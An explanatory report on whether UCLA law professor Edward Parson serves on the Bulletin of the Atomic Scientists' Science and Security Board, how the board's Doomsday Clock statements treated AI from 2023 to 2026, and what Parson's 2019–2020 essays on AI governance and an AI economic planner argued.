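# Edward A. Parson, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and AI in the Doomsday Clock statements

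## Who sets the Doomsday Clock, and whether Parson is one of them

The Doomsday Clock is a symbol of how close humanity is to a global catastrophe of its own making, which midnight represents. Each January, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a nonprofit media organisation based in Chicago, publishes the time left to midnight. The Bulletin's Science and Security Board, which has fewer than twenty experts, chooses the time and explains it in a written statement. In the latest statement, *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), the board set the clock closer to midnight than ever before. Much of the recent statements is about nuclear weapons and climate change, but the board also discusses artificial intelligence (AI) as one of the "disruptive technologies", the Bulletin's term for new technologies that could cause a catastrophe or make one worse.

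Edward A. (Ted) Parson, a professor of environmental law at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), works on climate change and AI, two of the subjects the board considers. If he were a member, he would share responsibility for its warnings about AI. No dated document from the Bulletin shows that he is or ever was a member.

### How the board chooses a time

Albert Einstein, J. Robert Oppenheimer and a group of University of Chicago scientists who had worked on the first atomic weapons founded the Bulletin in 1945. The artist Martyl Langsdorf designed the Clock for the cover in June 1947, when the Bulletin changed from a newsletter to a magazine. She set the hands at seven minutes to midnight. The Bulletin's *Closer than ever* (2025) includes a timeline of the changes since then. The hands moved to two minutes to midnight in 1953, after the United States and the Soviet Union had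 both tested hydrogen bombs. In 1991, when the Cold War was over and both sides had begun to cut their arsenals, they were set at 17 minutes. Climate change first appears among the reasons in 2007. Since 2020 the board has given the time in seconds: 100 that year, 90 in 2023, 89 in 2025 and 85 in 2026.

For the clock's first quarter of a century, Eugene Rabinowitch, the Bulletin's editor, alone decided whether to move its hands. He consulted scientists and other experts and explained his decisions in the magazine. Since his death in 1973, the Science and Security Board has made the decision collectively, according to Axios' *What to know about 2023's Doomsday Clock announcement* (2023). The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' web page *Science and Security Board* traces the group to the organisation's original board of directors of 1945, which a vote in 2008 divided into the Science and Security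 Board and a separate Governing Board. Presumably the undivided board set the clock between 1973 and 2008.

Setting the Clock is the first of six duties listed on that page. Members also represent the Bulletin in public, especially to the press. They serve as the magazine's editorial advisory board and advise its staff on articles and programmes. They track man-made existential threats (dangers that could cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation) and brief the president and the Governing Board on them. They also look for new contributors to the Bulletin and new members for the board.

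The Science and Security Board consults a second body, the Board of Sponsors, before it sets the Clock. Starkey (2024), writing for the Bulletin when it filled a seat on each board, called the Science and Security Board "the main entity responsible" for the Clock. Starkey wrote that the sponsors' role is to reinforce the importance of the Bulletin's work, and that they recruit new sponsors from among the most accomplished people in science and security. The sponsors have traditionally included many Nobel laureates, but the number has fallen from ten in January 2023, according to the Bulletin's press release *Doomsday Clock set at 90 seconds to midnight*, to nine in January 2025 and eight in January 2026. None of these descriptions gives the sponsors a vote or covers what happens when they disagree with the Science and Security Board.

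An explainer on the website Middle East Transparent adds that the board meets twice a year and that its members also consult colleagues in other disciplines. Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's president, told the Canadian magazine The Walrus for its article *The Doomsday Clock* that nobody arrives at the time by feeding data into computers. She described the procedure more fully in a 2021 interview, which Esquire Singapore reprinted as *The Truth Behind the Doomsday Clock* (2026). A climate scientist on the board may know very little about neurology, and nobody has a common scale for nuclear risk, laboratory safety and AI. So the Bulletin gets the experts to debate the risks together, then asks them to put nuance aside and decide whether things are getting better, getting worse or staying the same. Bronson called the result "a judgment by experts" and said that the experts find the exercise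 very uncomfortable.

Because the judgment is collective, any part of a Clock statement is hard to trace to one person. The 2025 and 2026 statements carry the names of the board and John Mecklin, then the Bulletin's editor-in-chief, but the passages on AI have no byline. Board membership alone would therefore not show that someone wrote a given sentence about AI. A biography at the back of a statement is also not conclusive evidence that the person helps set the Clock. The 2026 statement includes David Kuhlman, a management consultant who chairs the Governing Board, as an ex officio member, but his biography specifies that he "does not set the Doomsday Clock."

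### Edward Parson

Parson holds the Dan and Rae Emmett chair of environmental law at UCLA and is faculty director of its Emmett Institute on Climate Change and the Environment. The fullest account of his career is *Ted Parson*, on the environmental law blog Legal Planet. He studied physics in Toronto and management science in British Columbia, earned a doctorate in public policy at Harvard, and taught at Harvard's Kennedy School for twelve years and at the University of Michigan. He has worked or consulted for the White House science office, the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, the Canadian government and the UN Environment Programme. His book *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), on how countries came to cooperate against ozone depletion, won a prize from the International Studies Association. AI seems to be a later interest. UCLA's *Edward Parson*, an apparently older profile,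 doesn't mention it, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Edward Parson* describes him as studying the governance of "disruptive technologies including geoengineering and artificial intelligence". Geoengineering is deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate, such as reflecting some sunlight back into space.

That phrase, "disruptive technologies", is also the Bulletin's heading for AI. It is in wide use, and the coincidence is no evidence of membership.

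### The membership record

The Bulletin announces many of its appointments and from time to time publishes a full list of members, so it is possible to follow the board fairly closely from the end of 2022. In December of that year Spinazze (2022) announced two arrivals. Alexander Glaser, a Princeton specialist in verifying nuclear warheads, was returning after an earlier term from 2008 to 2014. Ambuj Sagar, a professor of policy studies at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi, was new. Spinazze also thanked four members whose terms had ended: Lynn Eden, Rodney Ewing, Sivan Kartha and Robert Rosner. Parson was neither arriving nor leaving. (Sagar is probably the member whose work comes closest to Parson's. He has written for the UN's climate panel and sat on a US National Academy of Sciences panel on the governance of geoengineering research.)

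Parson is not named on the Science and Security Board's web page from April 2024 or in the biographies printed with the January 2025 and January 2026 statements. The web page had eighteen names, including Inez Fung, an atmospheric scientist at Berkeley whom Starkey (2024) welcomed to the board that month. Manpreet Sethi, who runs a programme on nuclear issues at a New Delhi think tank, joined in July 2024. The January 2025 statement had sixteen biographies. In July 2025, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Jill Hruby joins the Science and Security Board* announced the next arrival, a former head of the US National Nuclear Security Administration. The January 2026 statement has seventeen biographies, including Hruby's.

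Two more people joined the board in June 2026, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists announced in *Jeffrey Lewis and Herbert Lin join the Bulletin’s Science and Security Board*. In August 2026, theirs was still the most recent board appointment on the organisation's news page, *What’s new at the Bulletin*.

This is good evidence for the period since April 2024. With three lists in less than two years, each with more than a dozen names, the Bulletin is unlikely to have forgotten a member. The evidence is weaker for the sixteen months before that. Physics World's *Doomsday Clock set at 90 seconds to midnight* (2023) gives the board 22 members in January 2023. If that count is right, at least five had left by April 2024, since the page then had eighteen names and Fung had only just arrived. One was probably Sharon Squassoni, a co-chair in December 2022 who is not on the later page. The announcements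 do not identify the others or cover the period before December 2022. In principle, then, Parson could have served a term that began before the first of these documents and ended before April 2024. A list of members from January 2023 or January 2024 would show whether he was on the board at that time.

There is no positive evidence of such a term, however, and Parson's biographies count mildly against it. The Legal Planet biography is thorough enough to include his advisory committees for the National Academy of Sciences and the US Global Change Research Program, and even his earlier career as a professional classical musician, but it does not mention the Bulletin. Neither do his profiles at UCLA and the Union of Concerned Scientists. This is weak evidence because all three biographies are undated, two include very little recent work, and a new appointment can take a long time to appear on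 a web page.

The Union of Concerned Scientists is a US advocacy group separate from the Bulletin, so Parson's profile on its site does not indicate that he sits on the Bulletin's board. The profile contains only his UCLA post, his research interests and a few lines about his past. It lists no title or office at the Union, so it is unclear whether he has a role there. At least one person, University of Maryland public policy professor Steve Fetter, holds positions at both organisations. He sits on the Bulletin's Science and Security Board and is a director of the Union.

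Writing an article for the Bulletin would not make someone a member either. The magazine publishes many outside writers, and finding them is one of the board's six duties. Rose Gottemoeller, the former deputy secretary general of NATO, was already a frequent contributor when she joined the sponsors in 2024.

On present evidence, it would be a mistake to call Parson a member of the Science and Security Board or attribute a Clock statement to him.

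### Who brought knowledge of AI

Most board members specialize in nuclear weapons, climate or biology. No member's entry in the April 2024 list or the January 2025 biographies contains the words "artificial intelligence", although AI appeared regularly in the statements by then.

The member with the nearest expertise in those years was Herbert Lin of Stanford University, who served from 2016 to 2025. Lin works on offensive cyber operations, information warfare, and what both mean for national policy. He was on the staff of the House Armed Services Committee in the late 1980s and on President Obama's commission on cybersecurity in 2016. By the time he rejoined the board in June 2026, the Bulletin was describing AI as one of his research interests. Alexandra Bell, who had succeeded Bronson as president, singled out his thinking about how AI affects nuclear escalation. His AI expertise concerns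 what happens when militaries and propagandists use the technology, much more than how the systems work inside.

Melanie Mitchell is a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems. She studies how humans and AI systems form abstract concepts and draw analogies, and she wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019). She also has doubts about existential risk from AI. Her biography appears in the January 2026 statement but not in the January 2025 one, so she must have joined, or at least first appeared on the published list, between the two. Lin had left by then, so Mitchell was the only one of the seventeen people in the 2026 biographies with a stated research interest in AI.

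Jeffrey Lewis, who joined the board with Lin in June 2026, is a scholar of nuclear weapons at Middlebury College. He has written two books on China's nuclear forces, and Bell welcomed him for his knowledge of nuclear risks in Asia and his skill with open-source intelligence, the analysis of satellite images and other public material. He also serves on the Frontier Red Team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The team tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. His role gives the board a view from inside a leading AI developer, which it had apparently lacked, since nobody in the lists of 2024, 2025 and 2026 states a position at an AI company. It also means that one of the people who will judge the danger from AI works with a company that sells AI. The Bulletin disclosed the role in its announcement, without comment.

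The sponsors have had AI expertise for longer. Eric Horvitz, a managing director at Microsoft Research and a well-known AI researcher, joined them in March 2017, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Meet our new board members* (2017). But the sponsors only advise the board, which sets the Clock. Lewis and Lin joined the board five months after the 2026 setting, so the January 2027 announcement is the first in which both could have a say.

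## What the board has said about AI since 2023

Horvitz's appointment in 2017 and Bronson's 2021 interview suggest that the Bulletin was worried about AI before chatbots made it widely discussed. The Bulletin's description of its mission circulating around the start of 2023 listed the misuse of AI alongside greenhouse gases, cyberattacks and the misuse of genetic engineering. The opening of the *2022 Doomsday Clock Statement* is less specific, naming nuclear weapons, climate change and "disruptive technologies in other domains" as possible causes of a catastrophe.

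### 2023: 90 seconds, and no mention of AI

On 24 January 2023 the board moved the Clock from 100 seconds to 90 seconds before midnight, "due largely but not exclusively" to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' press release. The Russian translation of the full statement, *Время беспрецедентной опасности* (2023) ("A time of unprecedented danger"), does not mention AI in its summary or in its sections on nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats and disruptive technologies.

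The technology section describes a mixed year. American voters had mostly rejected candidates who denied election results, and Russian cyberattacks on the United States and Europe had failed or never come. But disinformation and China's surveillance in Xinjiang continued, and Vladimir Putin threatened to attack the Starlink satellites that Ukraine was using. The board also discussed combat drones and American plans for satellites that could track mobile missile launchers. It made requests to governments about military contacts between Washington and Moscow, arms control, the Iran nuclear deal and disease monitoring.

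OpenAI had released ChatGPT only eight weeks before the 2023 statement, probably too late to affect the text. But two dangers in the 2023 section, disinformation and state surveillance, returned a year later as dangers of AI. The 2024 discussion of AI was therefore partly about concerns the board had already raised.

The 2023 document also includes biographies of all 22 board members, and Parson's is not among them. If he ever served, his term must have ended before January 2023 or fallen entirely between then and April 2024.

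### 2024: AI gets its own heading

Sara Goudarzi wrote in a Bulletin newsletter of 1 January 2024 that AI had taken up "a generous amount of real estate" in the publication's digital pages during 2023. Three weeks later the board left the Clock at 90 seconds to midnight. The press release, *Make No Mistake* (Starkey, 2024), named artificial intelligence in its headline, where the previous year's headline had referred more generally to "disruptive technology".

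The summary of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' 2024 Doomsday Clock statement, *A moment of historic danger*, has a passage headed "The dangers of AI", after those on nuclear weapons, climate change and biology. The board began the passage by describing a dispute among experts. Some respected figures feared that rapid progress in generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images) could threaten humanity's existence, while others thought such talk distracted from the harm AI was already doing. The board did not take a side, but it called AI a "paradigmatic disruptive technology" and said governments should expand their recent efforts to govern it globally.

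The board was more definite about particular uses of AI. It said AI could magnify disinformation and so keep the world from dealing with nuclear risks, pandemics and climate change. Armies were already using AI widely for intelligence, surveillance and training. The board singled out lethal autonomous weapons, which find and destroy targets without human intervention. Its strongest warning was that decisions to put AI in control of important physical systems, particularly nuclear weapons, could pose "a direct existential threat to humanity".

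AI was also the one "issue of special concern" in the summary's passage on biology. The board worried that a language model might help an individual identify, acquire and deploy a biological agent without the necessary training. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had called for stronger screening of orders for synthetic biological material. The board thought this useful but pointed out that the executive order was not legally binding.

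In the longer section on technology in *A moment of historic danger*, the board explained the reasoning behind its summary. It argued that AI can pose a physical threat only if it is linked to devices that can change the physical world, and gave the example of a nuclear launch button wired to ChatGPT. This would certainly endanger humanity, the board wrote, "but the existential threat would be from nuclear weapons, not AI". The board also described a real case from December 2023, in which researchers connected the output of language models to a robotic laboratory that then made new materials.

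The launch-button example matters for how the board ranks dangers. If a machine set off a nuclear war, the board would attribute the deaths to nuclear weapons and treat AI only as one way the war might start. By that reasoning, AI can hardly rank as high as nuclear weapons, however much it raises the chance that someone uses them. The summary is less strict because it treats the decision to hand over control as the direct threat. The two passages are compatible, but someone who read only the summary would find AI more alarming.

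The board was mildly hopeful about governments. It welcomed the European Union's proposed regulation, Biden's executive order, the 28-country Bletchley Declaration on AI risks, and a declaration on responsible military use of AI with 51 signatories. But it called such measures "only tiny steps" and asked the United States, China and Russia to begin a serious dialogue about every threat in the statement.

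### 2025: "highly speculative", but growing

In January 2025 the board moved the Clock from 90 to 89 seconds to midnight. The summary no longer had a separate heading for AI and instead discussed it in three paragraphs. Under biology, the board warned that AI had raised the risk of terrorists or countries designing biological weapons for which no countermeasures exist. Under technology, it asked how far armies would let machines make military decisions, including decisions about nuclear weapons. The third paragraph was about disinformation, which AI makes easier to spread and harder to detect. The board called disinformation a "potent threat multiplier", meaning that it makes all the other dangers worse.

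The section on disruptive technologies returned to the question that the board had left open a year before. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, had set off an intense debate about existential risk. The board called it "highly speculative" that this technology could be an existential threat "on its own", but predicted that the potential dangers, "existential or otherwise, will increase" with each generation of models. It also widened its earlier condition about physical harm, saying that the threat must pass through a device that can change the physical world or through "decisions that humans make about that world".

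In 2024 the board presented "highly speculative" as the opinion of one camp in a contested debate, but in 2025 it said this in its own voice, which moved it towards the sceptics. It also moved away from them by adding human decisions. The 2024 argument covered people who foolishly connect a machine to a weapon. The 2025 wording also covers a commander who trusts a model's bad advice and, presumably, a public that acts on a convincing fake.

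The condition is hard to dispute, because software that controls nothing and influences nobody can't hurt anyone. It doesn't show that the danger is small, though. That depends on how many devices and decisions people connect to AI, and how carefully. Nor did the board say why it expected the danger to grow with each generation, or how fast. The argument is most useful as a guide to where governments might intervene, namely at the connections. The rest of the section is largely a list of connections that armies were already making:

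- Several reports described AI in the systems that select targets in the war in Ukraine.
- Israel had reportedly used an AI-based system to draw up lists of targets in Gaza.
- The US military was asking contractors to build AI into its non-nuclear command and control systems.
- Russia, according to public statements, planned to put AI into its nuclear command and control, the people, procedures and systems through which a state decides on and orders the use of nuclear weapons.
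- The head of US Strategic Command had said that a human would always make the final decision on nuclear use, but that AI might conceivably be part of the systems that support the decision.

The evidence in this list is uneven. The items on Ukraine and Gaza rest on reports, the Russian one is a plan, and the last is a senior officer's view of what is conceivable. Together they support the claim that military AI was already in use in war and that nuclear states were considering it for the systems around their arsenals, but none shows AI in control of a nuclear weapon.

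The board saw two challenges in regulating AI. Countries would first have to agree on the domains, such as the military or biotechnology, where common rules should apply, and then on the rules themselves and how to carry them out. The board had made both points in nearly the same words in 2024. It again said it was fortunate that many countries recognised the need to regulate, and again cited Biden's executive order as a first step. President Trump had revoked that order on 20 January, eight days before the statement appeared.

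In the biological section, the board complained that governments and scientists hesitate to restrict AI in biological research because they fear missing important breakthroughs. It then listed five ways leaders could reduce biological threats, from better disease monitoring to dismantling weapons programmes, but none of them concerns AI.

### 2026: pathogens, nuclear decisions and a revoked order

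In 2026, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists set the clock at 85 seconds to midnight. In the opening paragraph of its statement, it listed AI, after nuclear war, climate change and the misuse of biotechnology, among the apocalyptic dangers that it said countries can reduce only by cooperating. It described only AI as a "potential threat".

The most serious warning about AI is in the biosecurity section, which lists AI as one of four major concerns. The board said that language models and biological design tools had grown exponentially more powerful over the year. Some tools could design new proteins, including harmful ones. Genome language models, which learn from genetic sequences much as chatbots learn from text, could design "novel functional viruses". The board reasoned that the risk of harm had risen because there are few safeguards against misuse and surprise favours the attacker.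 It added that companies have little incentive to put safety first, especially under the current US leadership. It gave no figures for the growth in capability and no example of an attack.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists is much more cautious about the same danger in the section on disruptive technologies. There it says that "some researchers are concerned" that people will use AI to design new pathogens, right after praising AI's part in predicting the structure of proteins and other molecules. Different members may have drafted the two sections, but the whole board put its name to both, so quoting either one alone misrepresents how sure the board was.

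The board treated mirror life, rather than AI, as the gravest biological threat. Mirror life refers to hypothetical cells built from mirror images of the molecules in natural organisms. Such cells might escape immune defences and predators and spread through most ecosystems. The board described them as a potential existential risk to all life on Earth, but did not describe AI-designed pathogens that way.

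The 2026 statement calls the military use of AI in logistics and planning "relatively benign". It says that AI in command and control may be a problem, particularly in decisions to use weapons, and most of all nuclear weapons. The board repeated the remark by the head of Strategic Command a year later, still describing it as recent. It added that even if a human is always involved in the decision, heavy dependence on "black-box systems", whose workings their users cannot inspect, could be a serious danger. This addition is important because the usual answer to worries about nuclear AI is an assurance that a human makes the final decision. A person who has only a machine's assessment to go on, and a few minutes to act on it, may have little real choice.

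The board replaced the hopeful passage about regulation with criticism of the Trump administration for revoking the executive order on AI safety. It called the revocation "a dangerous prioritization of innovation over safety" and saw the same priorities in other major powers. The European Union's AI Act had come into force, but the US government and industry lobbyists were pressing the EU to delay or weaken parts of it.

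The board also wrote more harshly about disinformation. In both earlier years it had said that AI-enabled distortion "may be" an important factor in keeping the world from dealing with its major threats, but now it said that the distortion "will likely remain an important obstacle". The board accused President Trump of personally distributing AI-generated videos about "medbeds", an imaginary medical technology from a conspiracy theory, and noted that Russia and China also use deepfakes in their disinformation campaigns. It complained that many platforms were moderating less, partly because they feared retaliation by politicians.

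The board no longer discusses whether language models could be an existential threat on their own, or the argument about links to the physical world. The public debate it mentions is now about the models' accuracy and their tendency to "hallucinate", or make things up. These omissions coincide with Lin's departure from the board and the arrival of Mitchell, a sceptic about existential risk, but the board gave no reason for them.

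Two of the summary's four recommendations concern AI. One is for the international community to cooperate on measures that make AI-created biological threats less likely, and to prevent the creation of mirror life. The other is for the United States, Russia and China to hold talks on "meaningful guidelines" for AI in their militaries, "particularly in nuclear command and control systems".

### Whether the treatment of AI grew

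It grew abruptly between 2023 and 2024, and since then the picture has been less clear.

| Year | Clock | AI in the summary | Sections that discuss AI | Requests about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 90 seconds | Absent | None | None |
| 2024 | 90 seconds | Its own heading, and a warning under biology | Biology, disruptive technologies | Expand global governance; set effective rules and norms |
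| 2025 | 89 seconds | Parts of the paragraphs on biology, technology and disinformation | Biology, disruptive technologies | Agree on domains, then on rules; govern AI and social media platforms |
| 2026 | 85 seconds | The opening list, a warning under biology, a paragraph of its own and two of four recommendations | Biology, disruptive technologies, and one passing mention under nuclear weapons | Limit AI-created biological threats; hold talks on military AI |

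AI was most prominent in the 2024 statement. That is the only year in which AI has its own heading in the summary, and the longer technology section was titled "AI and other disruptive technologies to watch". In 2025 and 2026 that section's title refers only to disruptive technologies. AI's share of the section has not grown since 2024, when it was the main subject of six of the nine paragraphs, compared with four of seven in 2025 and five of nine in 2026. The new mention of AI under nuclear weapons is half a sentence about rivalry over military AI.

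The clearest change is in the board's recommendations, which have become more specific. In 2024 the board called for more governance of AI in general. By 2026 it named the three countries that should talk and the weapons systems they should discuss. Its biological warnings also became more concrete. In 2024 it warned about individuals who might get help from a chatbot, and in 2026 about tools that can design working viruses.

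Some of the continuity between the statements comes from reused text. The sentence about "chaos, disorder, and dysfunction" in the information ecosystem appears in all three with small changes. In January 2024 the board wrote that the United States planned to deploy thousands of autonomous weapons "in the next two years", and in January 2025 it repeated this without changing the timeframe. Such repetition shows that a concern persisted, but it is poor evidence that the board had reexamined the issue. Changes in wording, such as from "may be" to "will likely remain", are probably better evidence of the board's thinking.

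### What moved the hands

Each of the four statements lists far more dangers than the board gives as its reason for the clock's setting. In 2023 the main reason was the war in Ukraine. In 2024 the board did not move the hands because the danger remained at an unprecedented level, and it warned readers not to take this as a sign of improvement. In 2025 it moved them by one second because worrying trends had continued while leaders and their societies failed to change course. In 2026 its reason was a "failure of leadership". It said that the major powers had become more aggressive and nationalistic, and that the international cooperation needed against all the threats was collapsing.

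AI is not the stated reason for any of these decisions. It comes closest in 2026, as one of the dangers that the lost cooperation was supposed to contain. The Bulletin's publicity can suggest a larger role for AI. The press release for the 2025 setting, *Doomsday Clock set at 89 seconds to midnight* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025), lists "disruptive technologies like artificial intelligence" among the factors, along with nuclear weapons, the climate crisis and biological threats. The Bulletin's website describes each of the longer sections as an account of how that area "contributed to the setting". Both descriptions are fair if they mean that AI is part of the overall danger the Clock represents. But they don't show that AI accounts for any particular second, and the board has never divided the seconds among the threats.

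The sequence of settings also gives little support to the idea that AI has been driving changes to the Clock. The largest change among the four settings, ten seconds, came in the year the board did not mention AI, and the Clock did not move in the year the board gave AI its own heading.

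## What Parson has said about AI and its risks

Parson's known writings on AI are three essays from 2019 and 2020, two of them with co-authors. They came out of AI PULSE, a project at UCLA's law school on the social effects of AI. The project had a grant from Open Philanthropy, a funder of research on AI risk. All three essays predate ChatGPT, so they may not match what he thinks now. None of them mentions the Doomsday Clock.

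No text by Parson on AI from 2023 to 2026 has turned up. He may well still work on the subject, since the host of the podcast The Great Simplification introduced him in 2025 as a scholar of both AI and geoengineering. But that interview was about reflecting sunlight to cool the Earth, and so was his talk at Mexico's Senate in August 2026, according to UCLA School of Law's *Earth System Interventions Law and Policy Project*. He discussed regulation and the longer-term consequences of AI in an undated episode of another podcast, Artificial Intelligence and You.

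### Harms between the immediate and the existential

In *Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context* (February 2019), Parson, Re and colleagues asked which effects of AI other researchers were neglecting. They thought most existing work fell into two groups. The larger dealt with systems already in use or close to it, and with questions such as who is liable when a driverless car injures someone or whether an algorithm is biased. The smaller dealt with existential risks from AI far more capable than people. Parson and his colleagues chose to work on the wide gap between the two.

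They set a lower and an upper limit to this middle range. Below it was the AI of the time, which mostly helped or replaced a doctor, a court or a company in a decision that somebody already made. Mid-range AI would do this on a scale that changed the effects, or do things that no single person or organisation does. For example, nobody decides what bread costs across a market economy, so an AI system that did would give somebody control over the price. The upper limit is human control, so AI with aims of its own belongs with the existential risks. They admitted that it may be hard to tell how much control people have.

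Many of the harms they expected in this range concern power. AI could shift power among individuals, companies and governments, or take over some of the work of legislatures, agencies and courts. It could give companies and politicians stronger ways to manipulate what people do and value. Deepfakes could weaken the shared beliefs that democracies and markets depend on. But the authors didn't assume that the harms would outweigh the benefits, and they expected the first direct effects to be mostly good, because companies generally sell things people choose to buy. They pointed out that this reasoning fails when a sale affects outsiders, or when a government uses AI on its citizens.

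The authors called existential risks important and said they left them aside because others were already doing excellent work on them, so the omission shouldn't be read as scepticism. The essay doesn't estimate how likely or how near a catastrophe is, so readers can't tell from it how worried Parson was about one.

### Governing a technology before its effects are clear

The same essay discusses a problem that David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, described in 1980. When a technology is new, governments can easily change its course, but they don't know what it will do. By the time they know, companies and users depend on it and resist any restriction. Parson and colleagues considered this difficulty real but not absolute. The essay cites a 2016 law review article in which Parson wrote about ways to overcome it, but doesn't explain them.

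They gave three reasons why AI would probably be harder to govern than other contentious technologies. AI has no clear definition, so a legislature will struggle to say what a regulator is responsible for. It can transform many other fields, including scientific research, so its effects are unusually broad. Even experts often can't explain how a deep learning system reaches its results.

The essay mainly advises studying who decides to develop, train and deploy a system, what they want, and what their rivals are doing. It argues that individual companies lack the knowledge and authority to deal with the wider effects of their products, and that this would take a larger arrangement, whether state regulation or cooperation among governments, companies, universities, research funders and professional bodies. The essay doesn't state a preference between these arrangements.

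*Could AI Drive Transformative Social Progress?* (Parson, Lempert and colleagues, September 2019) is somewhat more specific. It suggests giving individuals property rights in their data, limiting how much data one company may hold, changing intellectual property law and enforcing antitrust law more strongly. It describes these ideas briefly and doesn't examine how well any of them would work. The essay doesn't mention that limiting a company's size or data holdings requires less foresight than writing a rule against a particular harm, because the limit applies whatever the technology turns out to do. Such a limit does nothing about the other half of Collingridge's problem, though, since large companies would fight it.

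### What he hoped AI could achieve

The September 2019 essay came from two days of discussion in a group of six. The group had noticed that predictions of an AI dystopia often explain how it would come about, while predictions of great benefits tend to be vague. So they started from a good outcome, a freer and more equal society, and asked what it would require.

The group drew an analogy from economic history. Early supporters of free markets expected them to make people more equal as well as freer, by breaking up the old aristocratic order. Then industrial machinery favoured large factories, and wealth became concentrated among their owners. Antitrust laws and labour unions later restored some of the balance. The group wondered whether AI could bring the freedom and equality that those early supporters had expected from markets.

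Much of their answer depends on whom an AI system serves. They argued that Amazon, Facebook and Uber ran their algorithms mainly for their own benefit. An assistant that worked only for its user could negotiate purchases and contracts, explain legal rights, or help the user make decisions that fit their long-term goals. Drivers could use AI to bargain collectively with ride-sharing companies. In politics, an AI moderator could give more reach to people who argue reasonably than to people who shout.

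The group also proposed changing how AI makes decisions. Most systems look for the option that scores highest on a single measure. The group suggested using "robust decision-making", a method from policy analysis for finding an option that turns out acceptably under many different assumptions about the future and about what people value. They guessed that this would make AI more tolerant of disagreement, but acknowledged that nobody had shown it.

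They acknowledged several obstacles. A loyal assistant must distinguish what its user wants now from what is good for the user in the long run, without being paternalistic. It must also refuse to help a user plan a murder. Funding is another obstacle, because a system that passes its gains on to users won't make investors rich. The group took OpenAI's move from a nonprofit to a for-profit structure as a warning. They considered donations, cooperatives and user fees, and even an AI business that competes ruthlessly at first but is bound in advance to give its technology away later. They called the programme "bold, under-specified, and incomplete" and did not expect it to prevent large job losses.

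### Max, an AI that corrects prices

Parson's own essay, *Max* (2020), is the most developed of the three. It is about whether AI could run an economy better than markets do. Parson posted the paper in December 2019 and revised it in February 2020. The Cascade Institute, a research centre, published another version that October. At the time, the institute listed Parson as a member of its Scientific Advisory Board, which is a different body from the Bulletin's board.

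The question comes from a dispute among economists that began after the Russian Revolution. Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners could never match markets, because the information planners need exists only in the prices that buyers and sellers arrive at. Oskar Lange replied that planners could find the right prices by trial and error, and later that computers had made this easy. Parson thought the argument had stalled because both sides were guessing about future computers. He therefore gave his imaginary AI, Max, unlimited computing power but not unlimited data. He also assumed that goods are still scarce, people choose what they buy, and many still work, mostly in companies.

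Parson argued by elimination. He first considered having Max tell each company what to produce and send it the materials. The quantities might match perfectly, but the managers would still have their own interests and know things that Max doesn't. They could cut quality, skim off supplies or mistreat their workers. Parson rejected the idea because more computing power wouldn't solve this.

In the next case, Max sets prices and leaves companies to decide what to make. Managers can now earn profits by running their companies well, which removes much of the problem. But Max has to collect enormous amounts of data, and for most goods it would only arrive at the price the market would have produced anyway.

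Parson therefore preferred a third version, in which buyers and sellers agree on a price and Max then adds a tax or subsidy for the effects on everyone else. Economists call this a Pigovian tax, after Arthur Pigou. To take invented figures, if a litre of fuel sells for $1 and burning it does 40 cents of damage to other people, the buyer pays $1.40. Subsidies make goods that benefit others, such as health services, cheaper. The scheme is roughly a carbon tax extended to every side effect in the economy.

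Max would also tax away the excess profits that companies make by dominating a market. It could raise ordinary taxes without discouraging trade. If a buyer would pay up to $10 for something and the seller would accept $6, Max could take $1 of the $4 difference and the sale would still go ahead. To do this, it would need information on what everyone is willing to pay for everything, and Parson acknowledged how intrusive that would be.

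He concluded that such a system was plausible under his strong assumptions, but not that it would be good. He also saw no easy way to introduce it. He thought voters were very unlikely to adopt it outright without a severe economic crisis, and that taking over the planning systems of giant companies would amount to a revolution.

### Can anyone be trusted with Max?

Two free-market organisations have criticised the idea. Human Progress' *AI Can't Replace Free Markets* objects that such plans ignore how property, prices and profit generate information. The Montreal Economic Institute's *Markets and Machines* adds that no computer can plan for future tastes and technologies, many of which don't exist yet. Both objections are strong against an AI that sets quantities or every price, but weaker against the version Parson preferred, which keeps private property, market prices and profit, and lets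 anyone try to sell something new.

Part of the objection still holds, because Max must put a price on harms that nobody buys or sells, such as polluted air. Parson answered that governments already estimate these costs with crude methods, and that Max could at worst do the same. That is a reasonable reply to anyone who accepts those estimates. He also recognised that people might bargain less carefully if they knew Max would adjust the result, which would make the market prices Max starts from less reliable.

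Parson himself raised a more serious, political objection. Anyone who could influence Max's goals even slightly would gain enormous power, and Max's apparent neutrality might hide their influence. Colleagues with personal or family experience of the Soviet Union and similar states warned him that Max would lead to tyranny, and he agreed that the danger was real. An AI that can set a different price for each person can charge more to members of an unpopular religion, or even to people who are grumpy.

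His reply was to limit politicians' say over Max's goals to roughly four numbers, measuring how much society dislikes inequality, how much it values the future relative to the present, how much risk it will accept, and how it weighs material consumption against things like a healthy environment. A legislature or a jury of citizens could debate these choices, which are too general for a company to twist in its own favour.

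But somebody still has to turn four numbers into millions of price adjustments, and a company or an official would try to interfere at this step. Parson saw the problem but could recommend only vigilance, as much transparency as possible and a right of appeal for people whom Max harms. His proposal protects the public's choice of goals much better than it protects the system that carries them out.

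The essay ends with a danger that could arise even if Max were never built. Companies were already building many of the necessary abilities for their own purposes. Parson feared that those who controlled powerful AI would use it to gain more wealth and political power, and then use these to strengthen their hold, with possibly "profoundly dystopian" results. He called for large public investment in AI designed for the public benefit. He doubted that governments could simply borrow commercial systems, because a company has no need to measure people's well-being or the full cost of pollution.

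### Comparisons with other technologies

In the February 2019 essay, Parson and colleagues likened AI to electricity, the steam engine and fossil fuels because it could change so many other fields. The comparison fits their interest in the middle range, since steam engines transformed societies without having any aims. For the same reason, the comparison can't help in judging whether AI might escape human control. The essay has no comparable discussion of nuclear weapons.

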